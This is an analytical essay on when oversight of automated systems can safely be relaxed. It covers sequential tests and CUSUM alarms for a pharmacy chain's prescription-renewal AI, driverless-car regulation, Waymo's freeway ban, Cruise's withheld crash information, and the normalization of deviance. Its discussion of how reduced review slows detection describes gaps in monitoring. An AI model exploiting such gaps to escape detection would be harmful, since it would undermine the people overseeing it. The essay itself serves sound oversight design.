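### A test that allows repeated checks

In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald developed a sequential test, which lets people look at the data as often as they like. It compares two failure rates: the limit, r₁, and a rate that is comfortably safe, r₀. After n decisions with k serious errors, the evidence ratio is:

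L = e^(n(r₁ − r₀)) × (r₀/r₁)^k

L measures how much better the safe rate explains the record than the limit does. The chain relaxes review if L reaches 20 and restricts the AI's use if L falls to 1/20. In between, it holds the bar and collects more data. If the AI's true error rate is at the limit, the average value of L stays at 1 however long the record gets, so the chance that L ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20. If the true error rate is at the safe rate, the chance that L ever falls to 1/20 is also at most one in 20.

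Suppose the safe rate is half the limit, or five serious errors a month. Each serious error then halves L, and every 13,900 decisions without one doubles it. An AI with no errors at all would pass after about 60,000 decisions, twice what the rule of three requires for a single test. The table shows the limits when the chain checks once a month:

| Months of full review | Most errors allowed by the ordinary 95% test | Relax if total errors are at most | Restrict if total errors are at least |
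| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 12 |
| 2 | 12 | 10 | 19 |
| 3 | 20 | 17 | 26 |
| 4 | 29 | 24 | 34 |

The sequential test is stricter on each date because it allows monthly checks. An AI at the safe rate would still have about a 59% chance of passing within two months and 79% within three. With continuous checking, it would need about 180,000 decisions on average, compared with about 330,000 for a single test with the same two error limits.

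An AI that was only slightly better than the limit could stay between the two thresholds for a long time. That is reasonable, since the chain would have little evidence either way, but the rule should set a date for deciding what to do if the test is still inconclusive.

### An alarm for deterioration

A sequential test is a poor way to detect that a good system has become worse. After two safe years L would be very large, and many new errors would have to accumulate before it fell to 1/20. Engineers use a different running total for this, called a CUSUM (cumulative sum), which does not let past good results build up.

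The score starts at zero. Each serious error that physicians find adds one point, and each reviewed decision subtracts a small amount, but the score can never go below zero. The amount to subtract depends on the normal rate, r₀, and the bad rate the chain wants to detect, r₂:

(r₂ − r₀) / ln(r₂/r₀)

If serious errors normally occur 0.5 times per 10,000 decisions and the chain wants to detect a tripling to 1.5, the score falls by 0.91 for every 10,000 decisions reviewed. Under full review, the score gains about five points and loses nine in a normal month, so it stays near zero. If the error rate triples, the score rises by about six points a month overall.

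The chain raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold. With a threshold of five, a healthy AI would trigger a false alarm about once every 7.6 million reviewed decisions, or roughly once in six years of full review.

A simpler alarm would compare each month's observed error rate with the limit, but a single error can change that rate sharply, just as a single shutdown can for a small airline's engine shutdown rate. If physicians reviewed 5,000 decisions a month, a single serious error would put the observed rate at twice the limit.

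### One year of relaxation, then a bad update

Suppose the AI makes serious errors at half the permitted rate. Physicians find six in the first month, which is too many to pass, and three in the second. The total of nine is within the limit of ten, so the chain moves to checking 20% of renewals.

The second test starts from zero, because patients now receive their drugs before anyone checks, so problems may appear that earlier review would have prevented. It also takes much longer, because physicians review only 20,000 decisions a month. After ten months they have reviewed 200,000 and found nine serious errors. The AI passes again, and the chain reduces review to 5%.

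Then a software update triples the error rate to 15 a month, which is 50% above the standard. The time until the alarm depends on how much the physicians are reviewing:

| Share reviewed | Serious errors found per month, before and after | Average time to an alarm at five points | Serious errors the AI makes by then |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 5, then 15 | 23 days | 11, mostly caught before they take effect |
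| 20% | 1, then 3 | 3.8 months | 57 |
| 5% | 0.25, then 0.75 | 15 months | 227 |

The alarm needs about 75,000 reviewed decisions at any level, so cutting review to a twentieth makes detection take 20 times as long.

The chain can recover some of this time by lowering the threshold when it reviews less, because less review also produces fewer false alarms. At 20% review, a threshold of three would detect the change in 2.1 months, after about 32 serious errors. At 5% review, a threshold of two would detect it in 5.4 months, after about 81. Either combination would cause a false alarm every three or four years.

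A better remedy is to return to full review for a month after every significant update, when a sudden change is most likely. This would usually catch the tripling within the month. It wouldn't catch changes nobody announces, such as a shift in the mix of patients using the service, so the chain still needs the alarm.

These times also assume that physicians recognize every serious error. If they missed three in ten and nobody adjusted the alarm, detection with a threshold of five would take two and a half times as long.

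### What real rules do with a good record

California comes closest to a staged rule. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) revised its driverless vehicle regulations in April 2026. Companies must test with a safety driver, then without one, before they can apply for commercial deployment. The regulations require at least 50,000 test miles at each phase for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones, along with a safety case (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026).

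These distances can't prove much by themselves, so most of the evidence has to come from the safety case. Fifty thousand miles without an injury crash would rule out only rates above 60 per million miles, about 16 times the human benchmark that Waymo uses. According to the law firm Covington (2026), the DMV must find that the vehicle poses no "unreasonable risk" before allowing deployment, but the regulations don't define that phrase.

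In California, a good record therefore lets a company move to the next stage but doesn't lower the requirement. Nor does the record fully carry over when operations change. A company needs a modified permit for any of seven kinds of change, from the level of automation to the days of operation, and Covington says that a modification triggers further mileage and safety-case work. The DMV can also now restrict a company's fleet size, locations, speed or weather conditions, as well as suspend its permit.

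The US government has no performance standard for automated driving that it could adjust in response to a good record. *The Road Ahead for Driverless Vehicles* (Fischer, 2026) describes the national strategy of September 2026 as guidance that creates no binding obligations. NHTSA still investigates defects, oversees recalls and collects crash reports. It plans to develop tests of driving competence, and according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026), it hopes to finish them before President Trump's term ends.

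Federal rules limit the number of cars without standard controls, such as Zoox's. Fischer (2026) reports in *Green Lights and Red Flags* that the Department of Transportation has asked Congress to lift these limits and to require safety management systems and national data-sharing. Lifting the limits would relax the rules for the whole industry, regardless of each company's record.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to monitor how authorized vehicles perform against its safety principles and to publish regular reports. The Act also makes it a crime for a company to withhold certain safety information. A company must keep meeting the test under which it was authorized, and ministers can restrict, suspend or withdraw the authorization if it doesn't. The Act does not give a company an easier test after several good years. Ministers could use the monitoring results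 to revise the principles, but the revision would apply to every company.

The UN's vehicle standards forum adopted its first global rules for fully automated driving in June 2026. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a vehicle must perform at least as well as a competent human driver and manufacturers must keep monitoring it after deployment. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that the draft set no numerical performance requirements, so manufacturers have to argue in a safety case that no unreasonable risk remains. Field data can strengthen or undermine that argument, but a good record doesn't change what the manufacturer has to show. Countries can also adopt stricter rules.

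None of the four specifies in numbers how good a fleet's record must be before the fleet can expand, or how bad it must be before the regulator steps in. This lets officials respond to facts that a formula would not have covered, but companies can't know what to expect, and officials have to decide under pressure after something has gone wrong.

### Waymo's freeway ban

California used its power to impose limited restrictions in November 2026. Waymo had already paused freeway driving in May, after the construction-zone incidents that led to its June recall. It changed the software, and *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) reports that its cars began returning to freeways in July. In early November, three of them entered a construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. Another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280.

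On November 11, the California DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways but let it continue on surface streets. ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026) reports that neither incident caused a collision or an injury. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) quotes the DMV's explanation that the incursions had recurred despite the corrections made after May. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that Waymo then withdrew from freeways in its other markets.

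This reversal was sensible because it responded to near misses before a construction worker was hurt, and it covered only the conditions in which the cars had failed. Waymo's low rate of serious crashes on city streets did not justify keeping its cars on the freeways.

The conditions for returning are less clear. Waymo must provide enough evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles, but neither news report gives an amount. Freeway miles would be the wrong unit, since most include no closure. If Waymo's cars handled 300 varied and realistic closures without a mistake, the upper confidence bound on their failure rate would be 1% per closure. The DMV could set such a figure in advance and require Waymo to test its cars on some closures its engineers hadn't seen.

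### Cruise

In August 2023, California allowed Cruise to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any time of day. About a week later, after one of its cars collided with a fire truck, the DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet there, and the company agreed.

On the night of October 2, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, and the impact threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked but ran into her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact, and the car began to pull over with the woman trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

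Cruise employees knew about the dragging by the next morning, but the company's public statements concentrated on the human driver. When Cruise met DMV officials that day, it showed them a video, but nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud. The DMV said the video ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned of the dragging only later, from another agency. Cruise said it had shown the whole recording. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate concluded that staff had tried to play all of it, but that a poor internet connection had probably kept officials from seeing it properly.

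The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, saying the cars were unsafe and the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise stopped driverless service nationwide two days later and recalled 950 cars. Its chief executive resigned in November. Cruise had left the dragging out of its first written reports to NHTSA. It later paid a $1.5 million civil penalty for the omission and a $500,000 criminal fine for a false report. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

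The crash revealed a fault that every car in the fleet shared. The company's silence also cast doubt on the rest of its record, since Cruise had supplied most of it. The number of crashes could not have justified the suspension. Cruise had driven about five million driverless miles, and human drivers would have one or two serious crashes over that distance at the rates in Waymo's benchmark.

A rule should therefore treat withheld information as a separate trigger, with a response that doesn't depend on how severe the incident was. For example, the regulator could halt expansion as soon as a report is late or incomplete, and suspend driverless operation if the company knowingly left out a material fact. Otherwise, a company could gain by delaying a damaging report.

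### How relaxation goes wrong

People can relax a bar without deciding to. Rubber rings sealed the joints in the space shuttle's booster rockets, and the design assumed that hot gas would not damage the rings. After gas damaged them on flights that landed safely, engineers and managers at NASA and its contractor Morton Thiokol gradually came to treat some damage as acceptable. The sociologist Diane Vaughan later called this the "normalization of deviance".

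The night before Challenger's launch in January 1986, Thiokol engineers recommended waiting because cold would stiffen the booster seals. NASA managers objected, and Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven astronauts.

The engineers had looked for a link between temperature and seal damage mainly among flights with damaged seals, where it wasn't obvious. The presidential commission that investigated the accident also counted the flights without damage, which supplied the missing exposure, the number of flights at each temperature. All four flights with joint temperatures of 63°F or lower had damage, compared with only three of the 20 at 66°F or higher.

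A written rule can guard against this by counting as a failure any event the design was supposed to prevent, even when nothing bad follows. Someone may later show that the event is harmless, but people who don't gain from the next launch should decide whether to accept that, and record their decision.

Human supervisors also tend to stop monitoring a machine that usually works, which is known as automation complacency. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver had been streaming a television show on her phone and had spent about a third of the trip looking away from the road. The NTSB attributed her inattention to automation complacency. Uber had reduced its crews from two people to one some months before the crash.

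Better discipline alone won't solve this, because people easily miss rare errors even when they are trying to find them. In a 2005 experiment, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search cluttered images for tools. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did. The pharmacy chain's physicians would be looking for one serious error in 20,000 renewals. As the AI improved, they might find fewer errors partly because they were missing a larger share of them.

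The chain could measure this by adding made-up cases that contain known errors to the review queue. If physicians caught 70 of 100, the chain should divide the number of real errors they found by 0.7 to estimate the total. Regular test cases would also give reviewers something to find. But the made-up errors have to resemble real ones, or the measured catch rate will be too high.

Commercial pressure affects both the rule and the people who apply it. Thiokol was negotiating with NASA over its booster contract when its managers overruled the engineers. General Motors had told investors to expect $1 billion in revenue from Cruise in 2025. A company under this kind of pressure can weaken the rule without lying, by asking for a review of the standard only when it is close to failing it, or by classifying a borderline error as minor. Fixed definitions, outside reviewers and a public record of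 every exception make this harder.

### The cost of never relaxing

A regulator who never relaxes any requirement avoids these mistakes but accepts other losses. If a physician takes three minutes to check a renewal, reviewing all 100,000 decisions takes 5,000 hours a month, the work of about 30 full-time physicians. If the system makes errors at half the permitted rate, this review would prevent at most five serious errors a month, or one for every 1,000 hours. The same physicians could probably prevent more harm by treating patients.

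The second relaxation is harder to justify than the first. Over ten years, going from 20% review to 5% would save 90,000 hours (750 a month), but physicians would miss about 90 serious errors that they would otherwise have found and might have corrected. If the error rate also tripled once in that time, the AI would make about 49 additional serious errors before the alarm, even with the lower thresholds. The chain would then save about 650 hours for each additional error, compared with 1,000 if the rate never tripled, so it might reasonably decide to stay at 20%.

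The harm from holding back driverless cars is mostly crashes that the cars would have prevented. If Waymo's fleet could safely double and each added mile replaced a mile of human driving, keeping the fleet at its present size would mean about 42 more serious crashes a year than doubling it, at the rates in Waymo's data.

A permanent bar also gives developers less reason to pay for improvements beyond the minimum, because a good record never leads to fewer checks or permission for a larger fleet. Reviewers who have found no problems for years may start approving cases without reading them, so the company pays for full review but gets little of the protection.
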